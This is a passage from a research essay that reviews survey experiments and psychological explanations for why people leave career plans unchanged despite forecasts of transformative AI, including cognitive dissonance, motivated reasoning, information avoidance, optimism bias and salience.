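| Aoki and colleagues | The share of all jobs AI could replace | Ten-year forecast about 3.6 points higher in Japan and 2.3 in the US after reading 47%, not 14% | More willing to use AI in Japan only; no clear change in willingness to learn |
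| Lergetporer and colleagues | The share of one's occupation's tasks that machines can do | Estimate for one's own job up 13 points in highly automatable occupations | Further training up 4.6 points and retraining up 5.2 in those occupations |
| Golin and Rauh | Other workers' estimate of the risk in one's occupation | More support for redistribution after bad news | More willing to join a union; no clear change in retraining or changing occupation |

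The first and third experiments together suggest that telling people a fact about their own occupation changes their intentions more than giving them a date for AI in general. This may be because a general date leaves people to judge whether their own work will be affected. A bank clerk who reads that AI will transform work in 2030 still has to decide whether it will transform banking, but not if the clerk reads that machines can do most of a bank clerk's tasks. Lergetporer and colleagues describe another experiment, by Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, that fits this explanation. People who learned that automation had not reduced total employment became less concerned, but did not change what they said they would do about work.

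The other two experiments fit it less well. Golin and Rauh gave people a figure for their occupation and found no clear effect on retraining, while Aoki and colleagues gave a figure for the whole economy and found an effect in Japan. Menon and Zhang apparently did not ask about training, so their results cannot show whether giving people a date changes their intentions to train.

Part of the difference between the German and American results may come from how much people learned. Most of the Germans had underestimated the rating, often by a lot. In Golin and Rauh's experiment, about 55% of people saw a higher risk than they had expected, but most of the others saw a lower one, and the average surprise was only 2.4 percentage points. Such small, mixed surprises would hide an effect on the average person, but they would not explain why even people who received bad news were no more inclined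 to retrain, since Golin and Rauh accounted for the size and direction of each surprise.

The kind of information people received may also matter. The Germans saw experts' ratings of tasks that machines could already do, which implied that they should learn to do other tasks. The Americans saw other workers' guesses about job loss over ten years, which are weaker evidence about technology and don't indicate what to learn. Retraining was also probably easier to afford in Germany, where the state can pay some or all of the cost of courses longer than 120 hours.

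A larger experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could randomly give people a figure for either their own occupation or the whole economy, with or without a date, then ask everyone the same questions about training. Until someone does this, the advantage of occupation-specific facts is a reasonable guess based mainly on one German survey.

Even if the guess is right, it may not apply to transformative AI. Among the Germans who saw no rating, those who thought a larger share of their occupation's tasks could be automated were more likely to plan further training, but only up to a share of about half. Above that, plans for further training became less common, while plans to retrain for another occupation kept rising. People seem to see little point in improving their skills for a job that machines could mostly do.

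The Germans who saw a rating of how automatable their current job was did not choose less automatable occupations when Lergetporer and colleagues asked what they would retrain for. The rating gave them a reason to leave their job but no information about which other occupations were safer. They would need to know this to revise their plans if AI could do most intellectual work. In a separate experiment with employers, *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), information about automation also made respondents more likely to consider changing their own occupation, but most preferred to learn new skills in their current field.

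### Intentions and actions

All these results concern what people said they would do. If a worker reads that machines can do 75% of her occupation's tasks and is then asked how likely she is to take a course, she can guess which answer sounds responsible. Some of the German increase may come from workers giving that answer.

Lergetporer and colleagues came closest to observing an action when they offered respondents more information about courses and funding at the end of the survey. 38.6% asked for it, and people who had seen their occupation's rating were no more likely to ask than people who had not. This is some evidence against a real change in plans, but a lack of information may not have been what stopped people from training. About 45% of respondents said they could not afford training, about as many said their employer did not support it, and 35% said they lacked the time. Someone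 facing these obstacles might sincerely want to train but have no use for more information, and might still never enrol.

The experiments are also old by the standards of AI. Lergetporer and colleagues, and Golin and Rauh, surveyed people in spring 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the German ratings reflected what machines could do in 2019. Even the later surveys, by Menon and Zhang and by Aoki and colleagues, date from the first half of 2024. Since then, the share of American workers worried about losing their own job to AI has doubled in a year. People might now find an early date for transformative AI more believable than Menon and Zhang's respondents did, or they might have heard so many such forecasts that another one would change nothing.

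## Is cognitive dissonance the explanation?

Few participants in those experiments came to expect transformative AI soon, so the results don't show why people who do expect it might carry on as before. A popular explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding thoughts that conflict with each other or with one's behaviour. It may explain some unchanged plans, but it cannot apply to people who have always rejected the forecast. No one seems to have tested it directly on beliefs about AI, and the classic evidence for it is weaker than is often assumed.

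### Festinger's theory

The American psychologist Leon Festinger set out the theory in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957). He used "cognition" to mean anything a person knows or believes, including about their own behaviour. Two cognitions are dissonant if, taken by themselves, one implies the opposite of the other. The implication can be logical, or it can rest on custom or on what the person has learned to expect from experience.

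Suppose a 25-year-old trainee actuary says that AI may transform everything by 2032. He has just started several years of professional exams, which he expects to pay off over a 30-year career. If he means that AI will almost certainly replace actuaries by 2032, his belief is dissonant with taking the exams, because it implies that he shouldn't. If he means there is a 15% chance of this, the two hardly conflict, because an 85% chance that it won't happen makes the exams a reasonable bet. Someone who doesn't give a probability can therefore seem to be contradicting himself when he isn't.

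Festinger thought the discomfort depended on how important the thoughts were to the person, and on how many of their relevant thoughts conflicted with what they were doing. Psychologists often write this as a ratio, D / (D + C), where D is the total importance of the thoughts that conflict with the behaviour and C is the total importance of those that support it. Suppose the trainee's forecast conflicts with his behaviour and has an importance of 6, while the thoughts that support it are his salary (3), his enjoyment of mathematics (2) and his employer paying for the exams (1). The ratio is then 6 / (6 + 6), or one half. There is no agreed way to measure importance, so the ratio is useful mainly for working out what would make the discomfort rise or fall.

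The trainee can reduce it in four ways:

- He can change the belief, for example by deciding that 2060 is more realistic than 2032.
- He can change the behaviour, by leaving for work that pays off sooner.
- He can add a justifying thought, such as that the law will always require a human actuary to sign off a pension fund's accounts. If this thought has an importance of 4, the ratio falls to 6/16, or 38%.
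- He can play the matter down, by telling himself that forecasts about technology aren't worth losing sleep over. If this halves the importance of his forecast, the ratio falls to 3/9, or 33%.

Festinger expected people to change whichever thought was easiest to change. For the trainee, that is probably his forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. If he left, he would lose his salary and the work he has already put in, but he loses nothing by moving the forecast from 2032 to 2060, and nobody will check it. The theory therefore predicts that once people commit to a long plan, they will come to expect transformative AI later, or expect it to matter less for their own work.

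Even if dissonance explains why the trainee adopted his new beliefs, they might still be right, since the law may well protect actuaries.

### Who could be feeling it?

To feel dissonance, a person has to believe that transformative AI is coming soon, see that this conflicts with their plan, and be uncomfortable about the conflict. People who don't believe the forecast have no dissonance to reduce, and they are probably the majority. In the Swedish survey by Fors Connolly and colleagues, only about 13% of respondents expected machines to be able to do every job within ten years, which suggests that dissonance could explain only a minority of unchanged plans.

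Many people who do believe that transformative AI may come soon may not see a conflict with their plans. A medical student who thinks AI will change other jobs but not those on her own ward has nothing to reconcile, and neither does one who has compared her options and found medicine no worse than the rest. The student most likely to feel dissonance is one who thinks AI may well undo her own career and enrols anyway. But even she may not be uncomfortable, because she may think about AI when she reads the news and about medicine when she fills in forms, and rarely about both at once.

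Some people may have rejected the forecast because it was uncomfortable, which would have removed their dissonance. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish them from people who never believed the forecast. The second group is probably larger, since people in the first would have had to find the forecast at least somewhat convincing before rejecting it, and few of Menon and Zhang's respondents seem to have done so.

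### From one dollar to 39 laboratories

Festinger and James Carlsmith published the theory's most famous experiment in 1959. Students spent an hour on dull tasks such as turning pegs. The researchers then paid 20 of them $1 each, and another 20 $20 each (more than $200 today), to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. A third group of 20 told nobody anything. When the students later rated how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5, the average was 1.35 in the $1 group, −0.05 in the $20 group and −0.45 in the third group.

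Festinger and Carlsmith reasoned that $20 was a good enough excuse for the lie. Students who had lied for $1 had no such excuse, so they reduced their discomfort by deciding that the tasks had been quite interesting. On the same reasoning, a trainee with a very high salary has an obvious reason to continue training whatever he thinks about AI. A badly paid trainee has less of an excuse and should be more inclined to persuade himself that the forecast is wrong.

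Later researchers usually varied choice instead of payment. They asked students to write an essay supporting a policy they opposed, and told some they were free to refuse. A student who felt free to refuse could not blame the researcher for the essay, so she should have felt more dissonance and moved further towards supporting the policy. If the same applies to careers, a student who chose medicine freely should play down AI more than one whose parents pushed her into it.

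In 1983 Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper ran an experiment of this kind with 30 students, ten in each of three groups, and found a very large effect of 2.4 standard deviations. With groups this small, the difference between two groups is statistically significant only if it is at least about 0.94 standard deviations. If the true effect were half a standard deviation, a study of this size would usually miss it, and would exaggerate it when it did find it. If journals mostly published significant results, the published effects would be much too large.

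For *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues ran a version of Croyle and Cooper's experiment with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Students in three groups wrote for up to five minutes. The first group wrote arguments for an unpopular policy, which in nearly all of the laboratories was a rise in tuition fees, after an experimenter reminded them that they were free to refuse. The second was instructed to write the same arguments. The third, also told that they were free to refuse, suggested other policies for the university to consider. In 37 of the laboratories, the researchers had also asked about the unpopular policy at least a week earlier.

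| Average answer | Argued for the policy, free to refuse | Argued for the policy, on instruction | Wrote about other policies, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Rise in support since the earlier survey | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable while writing (1–5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
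| Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students feel much freer to refuse, but it made no detectable difference to their support for the policy. Students who received it were 0.03 standard deviations less favourable, and the data are hard to reconcile with an increase in support larger than about 0.04. Earlier reviews of such experiments had put the average effect at between 0.5 and 0.8.

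Arguing for the policy raised students' support for it by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with writing about something else, whether or not they felt they had a free choice. They still strongly opposed the policy, and they felt more uncomfortable and more conflicted after arguing for it. Vaidis and colleagues note that these results fit Festinger's original idea, in which inconsistency matters more than free choice.

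It also fits a more ordinary explanation that doesn't involve discomfort. People who spend five minutes thinking of reasons for a fee rise may find some of them convincing. The trainee might persuade himself in the same way whenever a relative asks whether AI will take his job. After explaining a few times why actuaries are safe, he may believe it more firmly.

The discomfort ratings do not settle whether discomfort drove the change in attitudes. Among students who argued for the policy and felt free to refuse, the more uncomfortable ones supported it less, whereas one might expect them to support it more if discomfort drove the change. Discomfort also did not account for the difference between the groups. Perhaps strong opponents found the essay both unpleasant and unconvincing. Vaidis and colleagues are cautious about this result because they did not design the experiment to test the role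 of feelings.

Other psychologists have defended the classic account. In *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) reanalysed the results by how free each student reported feeling, and found that only those who reported high freedom moved towards the policy they had argued for. But this feeling was not randomly assigned. The students who most opposed the fee rise may have both felt more pressure to write and refused to change their minds. If feeling free caused people to change their minds, it is hard to see why raising that feeling by two points on a nine-point scale had no effect.

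The preprint *Was this Registered Report pilot tested?* also criticises the replication report for mentioning no pilot test. Vaidis and colleagues did test 15 possible essay topics in advance, and the answers about freedom suggest that the main manipulation worked. The replication team replied to its critics in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) that much dissonance research uses samples too small to detect the effects in question.

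The replication varied choice, not money, so it did not test the effect of Festinger and Carlsmith's payments. It also provides little evidence about large commitments, because a student who has written three paragraphs for a committee has far less at stake than one who has spent years training. The commentary *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* draws on real-life evidence from military conscription and fraternity hazing, and such research would be more relevant to careers than another essay experiment. For now, it's reasonable to believe that acting against one's views is uncomfortable and can shift them a little. There is much less reason to believe that the discomfort causes the shift or is strong enough to overturn a firm forecast.

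### The flying-saucer group

The best-known field study of dissonance has fared worse than the laboratory experiments. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. The three psychologists and several paid observers joined the group by pretending to be believers.

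According to the book, the group had made little effort to recruit people before the date. When no saucer came, Martin received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. The believers then contacted newspapers to spread the news. Festinger and his co-authors argued that committed believers who have each other's support respond to a failed prophecy by recruiting, because each new believer makes the belief seem more plausible.

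Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, compared this account with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and with magazines of the time, and found that the group had been recruiting for months. In August 1954, Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's closest followers, sent a letter about the prophecy to more than 50 editors and publishers. *When Prophecy Fails* says that apparently none of them published it, but Kelly found it in the September issue of a magazine called *Roundhouse*. The researchers' own notes also describe "real proselytizing" of five teenage boys before the predicted date of the flood.

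The researchers also influenced what they were observing. Martin's followers treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed, and Riecken asked for help with his own doubts. When Riecken came back and announced that his doubts had gone, Martin brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood. So the book's main example of believers explaining away a failure came after one of its authors had rejected their first explanation and encouraged them to find another.

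Kelly's evidence about what happened before the prophecy failed is strong, because anyone can look up the magazines. His evidence that the belief ended afterwards is more mixed. The group broke up, and Martin's later followers compiled 24 books of her teachings without defending the prediction. But Kelly found no record that Laughead or his wife formally recanted, and he relies largely on their silence. In 1955 Martin told a magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted instead. Kelly rightly counts these statements as backing down, but people might also say such things to make an embarrassing failure less painful, so the statements don't count against dissonance as such.

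Kelly lists four studies of other failed prophecies, one of a Pentecostal group, one of a Baha'i group and two of the Jehovah's Witnesses. None found the surge in recruiting that Festinger predicted. Slate reports that none of the groups in *Expecting Armageddon*, a 2000 collection of such studies, responded with a zealous drive for new members, and that most made only minor adjustments to their beliefs. The religious scholar J. Gordon Melton argued in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* that testing times tend to strengthen religious groups. Kelly replies that of the five groups Melton cited as survivors, two fell apart immediately and a third lost many of its members. He adds that surviving groups are easier for scholars to find and study.

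The saucer group would be an odd model for unchanged plans in any case, because its leading members acted on their forecast. Laughead lost his job for promoting it. He told Riecken "I've cut every bridge" and "I can't afford to doubt". He was trying to reassure someone he took for a wavering friend, so these remarks are not quite a confession, but Festinger's theory predicts them from someone who had given up so much. By the same reasoning, people who have left a career because of short AI timelines would find it hard to accept evidence for longer ones. Dissonance could therefore distort forecasts in either direction, depending on what the forecaster has already done.

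### People with short timelines who live as before

In February 2025, CyrilB (2025) posted *Are you living in accordance with your stated AI timelines?* on an online forum, where three people replied. CyrilB quoted another post, whose writer claimed that AI might soon kill them and everyone they loved, and asked whether readers believed something similar and were living as if they did.

Nithin Ravi tried to make altruistic decisions on the assumption that AGI was close, but otherwise needed "to preserve my own sanity" and get through each day. This reply fits dissonance best, because Ravi holds the belief, sees that it might call for a different life, and mentions some strain. But Ravi does act on the belief when making altruistic decisions, and might sensibly have decided that worrying about it the rest of the time would do no good.

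Ulf Graf thought there was a high risk that AI or something else would soon greatly threaten humanity, but couldn't say how high or when. He loved teaching at a university and spending time with his family, and would carry on doing so however little time was left. Someone who would live the same way under every forecast has no conflict between what they expect and how they live. Graf also mentioned that his parents' houses in a Swedish forest would be a good place to survive an apocalypse, which gave him a kind of hedge he hadn't planned.

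VictorW argued that "99% business as usual" would be good enough for most people for several years. Even if 99% of fully remote jobs could be automated in about six to eight years, VictorW expected AI to take another five to 20 years to displace most of the workforce. That would be 11 to 28 years in total, or until roughly 2036 to 2053. On that view, a 50-year-old can reasonably keep their retirement plan, but a 20-year-old starting a long training course has more reason to take AI into account.

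VictorW's reply shows why such testimony is hard to interpret. The delay between a technology's arrival and its use is a serious argument for business as usual, and it may be why VictorW kept to it. But someone who wanted to keep an old plan and looked for a way to justify it could have written the same paragraph. To tell whether the argument or the plan came first, we would need to know what VictorW believed before settling on the plan.

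The thread shows that a few people who take the risk from AI seriously live much as before and can give different reasons for doing so. Three volunteers can't represent everyone with short timelines, so it can't show how common any of those reasons is. People who had nothing to explain or had already changed their lives may have had less reason to answer. The question also drew attention to an inconsistency that people might never have thought about, and nobody measured how uncomfortable they were.

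### Money after the end of the world

A stronger test is to offer people a choice whose payoff depends on whether their forecast is right. In 2011 the economists Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues did this with followers of Harold Camping, the president of Family Radio, an American evangelical radio network. Camping had calculated from the Bible that God would take up the faithful on 21 May that year and that the world would end on 21 October, according to Religioscope's *Apocalypticism experiment finds believers forego economic incentives in their end times beliefs* (2013). The economists offered his followers money payable either before 21 May or after it, and varied the amounts (*The economics of faith*, 2016).

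Varying the amounts can reveal private doubts. Suppose a follower can have $10 before the date or $200 after it. If she thinks there is only a 1% chance she will still be on earth to collect the $200, it is worth $2 to her and she takes the $10. If she claims to be certain she will be gone but privately thinks there is a 20% chance she won't be, the $200 is worth $40 to her and she waits. As the later payment grows, people with smaller doubts should start to choose it.

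The followers' choices matched their stated belief, so on this choice they had no inconsistency to explain away, at least until the date passed. They did not choose the payments after 21 May even when the economists made those payments more attractive. The economists concluded that the followers held "extreme, sincere beliefs" that did not respond to changes in price, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The demand for religious beliefs and the economics of faith* (2016).

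The trainee actuary's choices would look very different, even if he were just as sincere. Suppose he thinks there is a 30% chance that transformative AI will arrive by 2032 and make money worthless. Ignoring ordinary impatience and inflation, he should prefer a payment after 2032 to one today if it is more than about 1.4 times as large (1 / 0.7), and almost anyone else would too. Transformative AI might also leave money as useful as ever, in which case his forecast gives him no reason to prefer the earlier payment. A person can sincerely hold short timelines and still make ordinary choices, because a 30% chance of upheaval is far from certainty that the world will end.

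Someone who claims to be almost certain about 2032 is closer to Camping's followers. If he gives up money now for a pension he says he expects to be worthless, the simplest explanation is that he is less certain than he claims. Dissonance becomes a more plausible explanation only if there is evidence that he really holds the belief.

The Camping study is a limited model for career decisions. Members of a group formed around a single date were probably more convinced than most people who hold a forecast. Taking the earlier payment was also easy, and it cost them nothing if they were right. Leaving a profession is expensive and slow, and a forecast date for transformative AI gives no guidance on which profession to join instead. People who sincerely believe a forecast might therefore act on it in a simple choice about money and still not change careers.

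### Telling dissonance from disbelief and from a sound plan

Each explanation for why people leave their plans unchanged implies something different about what they believe before they commit, how they feel, and what they do later.

| Observation | Dissonance | Plain disbelief | A plan that needs no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast before committing to the plan | Transformative AI fairly likely soon | Unlikely soon | Fairly likely soon |
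| Forecast after committing, with no new evidence | Later, or less relevant to one's own work | Much the same | Much the same |
| Feeling when asked about the forecast and the plan together | Uncomfortable | Calm | Mostly calm |
| Advice to a stranger with the same forecast and options | More likely to suggest a change | Keep the plan, because the forecast is wrong | Keep the plan, for reasons that apply to both |

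Advice to a stranger is useful evidence because the adviser isn't defending a past decision of her own. If the medical student would tell someone in her position to choose a shorter course, her own reasons for staying look less convincing. She might still have a good reason to stay, such as a love of medicine that the stranger lacks, so the researcher would have to describe the stranger's tastes as well.

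A change in the forecast after a commitment would be better evidence, but people who enrol differ from people who don't. A lottery could get round this problem, and Dutch medical schools have at times used lotteries to choose among qualified applicants. Researchers could ask all the applicants for their forecasts before the draw and again a year later. Winners and losers would start out alike on average. If dissonance matters, the winners should come to expect transformative AI later than the losers do. The researchers should ask about AI in general as well as about doctors, because a year in a hospital might teach the winners something real about which medical tasks AI can do. They would also need to check whether the losers' forecasts had changed, since a rejected applicant may console herself by thinking that AI will ruin medicine anyway.

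The study would need roughly 230 winners and 230 losers to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as that of writing an essay in the replication, about a quarter of a standard deviation. All 460 would have to be people who began with short timelines, because only they could show the effect clearly. If such people made up 13% of applicants, as in the Swedish survey, the researchers would have to recruit about 3,500 people.

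Even a clear shift among the winners might only mean that people believe what suits them, which need not involve any discomfort. Festinger and Carlsmith's payments suggest a way to tell such wishful thinking from dissonance. Researchers could give a large scholarship to some of the winners, chosen at random. Those students would have an excellent reason to stay, so if dissonance is the cause, their beliefs should shift less than the other winners' beliefs. They would also have more to lose if AI made their training useless, so if wishful thinking is the cause, their beliefs should shift more.

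Neither the lottery nor the scholarships would show whether the students who kept both their forecast and their plan had good reasons. To find out, researchers could ask each student at the start what news would make her leave her course. She might write that she will switch if hospitals in her country halve the number of training posts in her speciality. If that happens and she switches, her plan did depend on the evidence. If she stays and gives a reason she had never mentioned, dissonance becomes a more likely explanation, although she may also have learned something in the meantime.

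## Which other psychological explanations fit the evidence?

People can also leave a plan unchanged without feeling any conflict between the plan and their beliefs. They might judge an unwelcome forecast too harshly, avoid hearing it, or assume it applies only to others. They might also underrate a danger they have never seen, misjudge how fast a trend compounds, or keep quiet because nobody else seems worried. Psychologists and economists have found all of these habits in other parts of life. How much they affect plans for transformative AI is mostly guesswork. The one study that directly compares several of them for AI uses survey data from 2022.

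### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning means holding unwelcome conclusions to a stricter standard of evidence than welcome ones. It can happen whenever a person prefers one answer, even without the earlier commitment and discomfort that dissonance requires.

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the file on a lawsuit over a road accident, with one person playing the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Both predicted what the judge would award, with a payment for accuracy, and then tried to agree a settlement, knowing that both would lose money if they failed. Among pairs who learned their roles before reading the file, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of pairs who learned their roles afterwards. Everyone read the same file, so the difference came from knowing, while reading, which side they would argue.

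A trainee actuary who first reads about AI timelines in his second year of exams already has a reason to hope that transformative AI is far off. He may fairly object that outsiders can't check METR's estimate, but then accept a forecast of a coming shortage of actuaries that they can't check either.

The bias can also favour the alarming answer. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017), in *Information Avoidance*, describe an experiment in which people read new estimates of global warming. Those who strongly believed in climate change revised their own estimates more after worse-than-expected news than after better-than-expected news, apparently because the bad news confirmed what they thought. A forecaster known for short timelines might welcome alarming evidence about AI for the same reason.

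Researchers could test for motivated reasoning about AI by comparing workers who learn that their occupation is safer than they thought with workers who learn that it is less safe. If their reasoning is motivated, they should revise their estimates more after good news than after equally surprising bad news. Golman and colleagues describe an experiment that found this pattern, in which people raised their opinion of their own intelligence or attractiveness after good feedback but did not lower it as much after bad feedback. The German workers in the experiment by Lergetporer and colleagues responded to bad news about their occupations, but their estimates stayed well below the typical rating. Motivated reasoning could explain some of that gap, but so could reasonable doubts about the rating.

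### Avoiding the information

Someone who doesn't want to believe a forecast can also avoid hearing it. Golman and colleagues count this as active avoidance only if the person knows the information exists and would turn it down even if it were free. A nurse who has never come across an AI forecast, or hasn't had time to read one, isn't actively avoiding it.

Researchers can measure information avoidance by charging people for it. In *Fantasy and Dread*, Ganguly and Tasoff offered people tests for two herpes viruses. To avoid learning the result, 5% gave up $10 for type 1 and 16% did so for type 2, which most of them considered more serious. People were more likely to avoid the news they feared more, but even for type 2 the great majority kept the money and learned the result.

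Huntington disease offers a closer parallel to a long career plan. This incurable inherited illness usually begins between the ages of 30 and 50 and leads to death about 20 years later. A child of someone with the disease has a 50% chance of inheriting it, and a blood test can show whether they have. In *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey followed 1,001 people at risk who had not taken the test when they joined the study. Only about 7% took it over ten years, although the laboratory charge was $200 to $300.

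People who remained untested underestimated their chance of having the disease. Among those whose symptoms made examiners at least 99% confident that they had it, the average estimate was 52%, and 11% said there was no chance. People who knew they had the gene were more than twice as likely to retire in a given period as people who knew they didn't. Untested people retired at the same rate as those who knew they didn't have it, rather than at a rate in between. Only untested people with the strongest symptoms showed any sign of retiring at a higher rate.

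Oster and colleagues explain this with a model in which people get pleasure from looking forward to a good future, and can choose what to believe as long as they don't take the test. Suppose a woman's true risk of the disease is 60%. A healthy life is worth 1 and a life with the disease is worth 0, but making the wrong plan reduces either value by 0.5. Planning for health is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−0.5), or 0.1. Planning for illness is worth 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0, or 0.2, so on these figures she should plan for illness.

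Now suppose she values anticipation a fifth as much as the real thing. If she convinces herself that she is healthy, looking forward to a healthy life adds 0.2, for a total of 0.3. In the model people act on what they believe, so she will plan for illness only if she believes her risk is at least 50%. Anticipation then adds at most 0.05, for a total of at most 0.25. She is better off convincing herself that she is healthy, and with these numbers she would do so until her true risk passed 65%. If she valued anticipation more than half as much as the real thing, she would refuse even a free test.

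The model doesn't fit the evidence perfectly. It predicts that people at moderate risk will convince themselves they are safe, but untested people with few symptoms put their risk at about 40% on average. The disease can also make people less aware of their own symptoms, as the title of a later paper, *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, suggests. Oster and colleagues argue against the simpler explanation that the patients were confused, because even people with mild symptoms failed to raise their estimates, and confusion would not consistently push estimates down.

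If people treat AI in the same way, someone who gives transformative AI a 40% chance will plan as though the chance were zero. This would not prove that she was pretending, because in the model, when both kinds of wrong plan are equally bad, the ordinary plan is the right one whenever the risk is below 50%. Retirement is also a yes-or-no choice, whereas a student can respond to a moderate risk by borrowing less or choosing a more flexible course.

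Nobody can learn for certain whether transformative AI will arrive by 2035, so a person who skips the forecasts gives up less information than a patient who refuses a blood test. Avoidance also doesn't easily explain why the people who use AI most at work fear it most, since they regularly encounter the source of the bad news. Perhaps, though, their employers require them to use it.

### Optimism about oneself

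Many people accept bad news about a group they belong to but assume that they will be exceptions. This is usually called unrealistic optimism, after Neil Weinstein's *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (1980). Weinstein asked 258 American students how their chances of experiencing 42 events compared with their classmates'. On average, they thought good events were more likely to happen to them and bad events less likely. They rated their chance of being fired from a job about 30% lower than their classmates'.

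In a second study, Weinstein had students list what affected their own chances, then showed the lists to other students. Those who read the lists became less optimistic about their own chances, but were still too optimistic. People seem to know their own advantages and forget that others have them too. A solicitor may think AI won't replace her because her clients trust her, without considering that other solicitors' clients trust them just as much.

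Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events: A Cautionary Note* (2011) that comparisons like Weinstein's can make accurate people look biased. Suppose AI will take ten jobs out of 100, and everyone knows whose. The average risk is 10%. Ninety people are 10 points below the average and ten are 90 points above it, so the differences average to zero. But if a researcher asks them to compare their risk with the average on a scale from −3 to +3, the 90 might reasonably choose −1, while the ten can choose no higher than +3. Even if all ten choose +3, the average answer is (90 × −1 + 10 × 3) / 100, or −0.6, which looks like optimism even though nobody is wrong.

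Weinstein and three colleagues replied in *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* (Shepperd and colleagues, 2013) that such criticisms mainly affect studies that average people's comparisons of themselves with others. Researchers can avoid the problem by checking people's predictions against what happens to them, but for AI and jobs, most of those outcomes are still in the future.

The evidence on job loss in general shows only mild optimism. American workers surveyed in 2024 gave themselves a 13% chance of losing their job within a year, while Hartley and colleagues, using a different survey, put the actual rate at 16%. Hartley and colleagues also found that workers see a 20% chance of losing their job to AI within two years, which does not suggest much optimism. But a worker could be too pessimistic about her own job and even more pessimistic about everyone else's, and so still think she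 is safer than other people.

Researchers can detect some of the errors in advance. Suppose 100 actuaries all expect AI to halve their number, and 80 of them expect to be among the 50 who remain. At least 30 of them must be wrong, though nobody knows which ones. Finding this pattern in a real profession would be good evidence that people exempt themselves without justification.

### What people have seen for themselves

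Salience is how much something stands out and holds a person's attention. People tend to give more weight to a risk that is vivid or that they have experienced than to one they know only from statistics. They may therefore ignore a fact they know well.

*Salience and Taxation* (Chetty, Looney and Kroft, 2009) found that shoppers in an American supermarket gave more attention to sales tax when they could see it on the shelf. American shops usually leave the tax off the price tag and add it at the till. When the researchers put tags on some products showing the price with tax included, sales of those products fell by about 8%, even though most shoppers already knew about the tax and would have paid the same total either way.

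People may know about an AI forecast but overlook it when they make decisions, as shoppers can with a tax they know about but don't see. Two accountants might both put the chance of transformative AI by 2035 at 30%. If one of them has watched an AI system finish her monthly accounts in four minutes, she will probably think about that figure more often and may act on it sooner. The Ohio student who left business analytics after noticing that AI could do her coursework fits this explanation. Salience can also lead people to underestimate AI. An accountant who has seen AI add up a column wrongly may still remember the mistake after the technology has stopped making it.

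### Ford's test

Ford (2026), in *Substance or Spectacle?*, tried to find out which of three explanations best fits why workers expect AI to affect others more than themselves. His policy bulletin for the Phoenix Center, a Washington research group, uses a Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 American adults from December 2022. Rainie, Anderson and colleagues (2023) report in *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* that 62% of respondents expected AI in the workplace to have a major impact on workers generally over the next 20 years, but only 28% expected one on themselves.

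Ford analysed the answers of 5,145 people with jobs, leaving out those who were unsure. He calculated what he calls the translation rate, which measures how far concern for workers in general carries over to concern for oneself. In his data, it is essentially the share of people expecting a major impact on workers in general who also expect one on themselves, minus the share of the other respondents who expect one on themselves. The rate would be 1 if the first share were 100% and the second 0%, and 0 if the two shares were equal.

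As with the workers who expected layoffs in their industry but not for themselves, a rate below 1 doesn't mean that anyone is mistaken. For this reason, Ford compared the rates of people who said they used AI often and people who said they used it less. He argued that the three explanations predict different results:

- If salience explains the gap, the rate should be higher among heavy users, because they have seen what AI can do and find it easier to imagine AI affecting their own work.
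- If motivated reasoning explains it, the rate should be lower among heavy users, because they know AI's faults and can use them to reassure themselves.
- If people have a fixed tendency to think themselves safer than others, the rate should be the same in both groups.

Before comparing the groups, he weighted the light users to match the heavy users on characteristics such as age, income, education and industry. The table gives the estimated share of each group that expected a major impact on themselves.

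| Expects a major impact on workers in general | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| No | 8.6% | 8.8% |
| Yes | 48.7% | 59.1% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 40.0 | 50.3 |

The bottom row is the translation rate in percentage points. Ford gives the rates as 0.40 and 0.50 in his results, and as about 0.41 and 0.51 in his introduction. The difference of about 0.10 between the two rates is unlikely to be due to chance, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.17. Ford concludes that the result favours salience over motivated reasoning.

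That conclusion depends on heavy users having seen AI perform tasks, and the survey didn't establish that they had. Pew conducted it less than three weeks after the release of ChatGPT and asked people how often they thought they interacted with AI. Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* includes spam filters, music playlists and product recommendations among its examples of AI. Among people who could identify all six of Pew's examples, 44% said they interacted with AI at least several times a day, compared with 12% of those who could identify two or fewer. Many of Ford's heavy users may therefore have known that their email used AI without having tested AI's limits on their own work.

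Ford also treats expecting a "major impact" as concern, even if the impact is good, so a designer who looked forward to working twice as fast would count as concerned about herself. Rainie and colleagues report that, in the full survey, 16% expected AI in the workplace to help them more than hurt them, and 15% expected the reverse.

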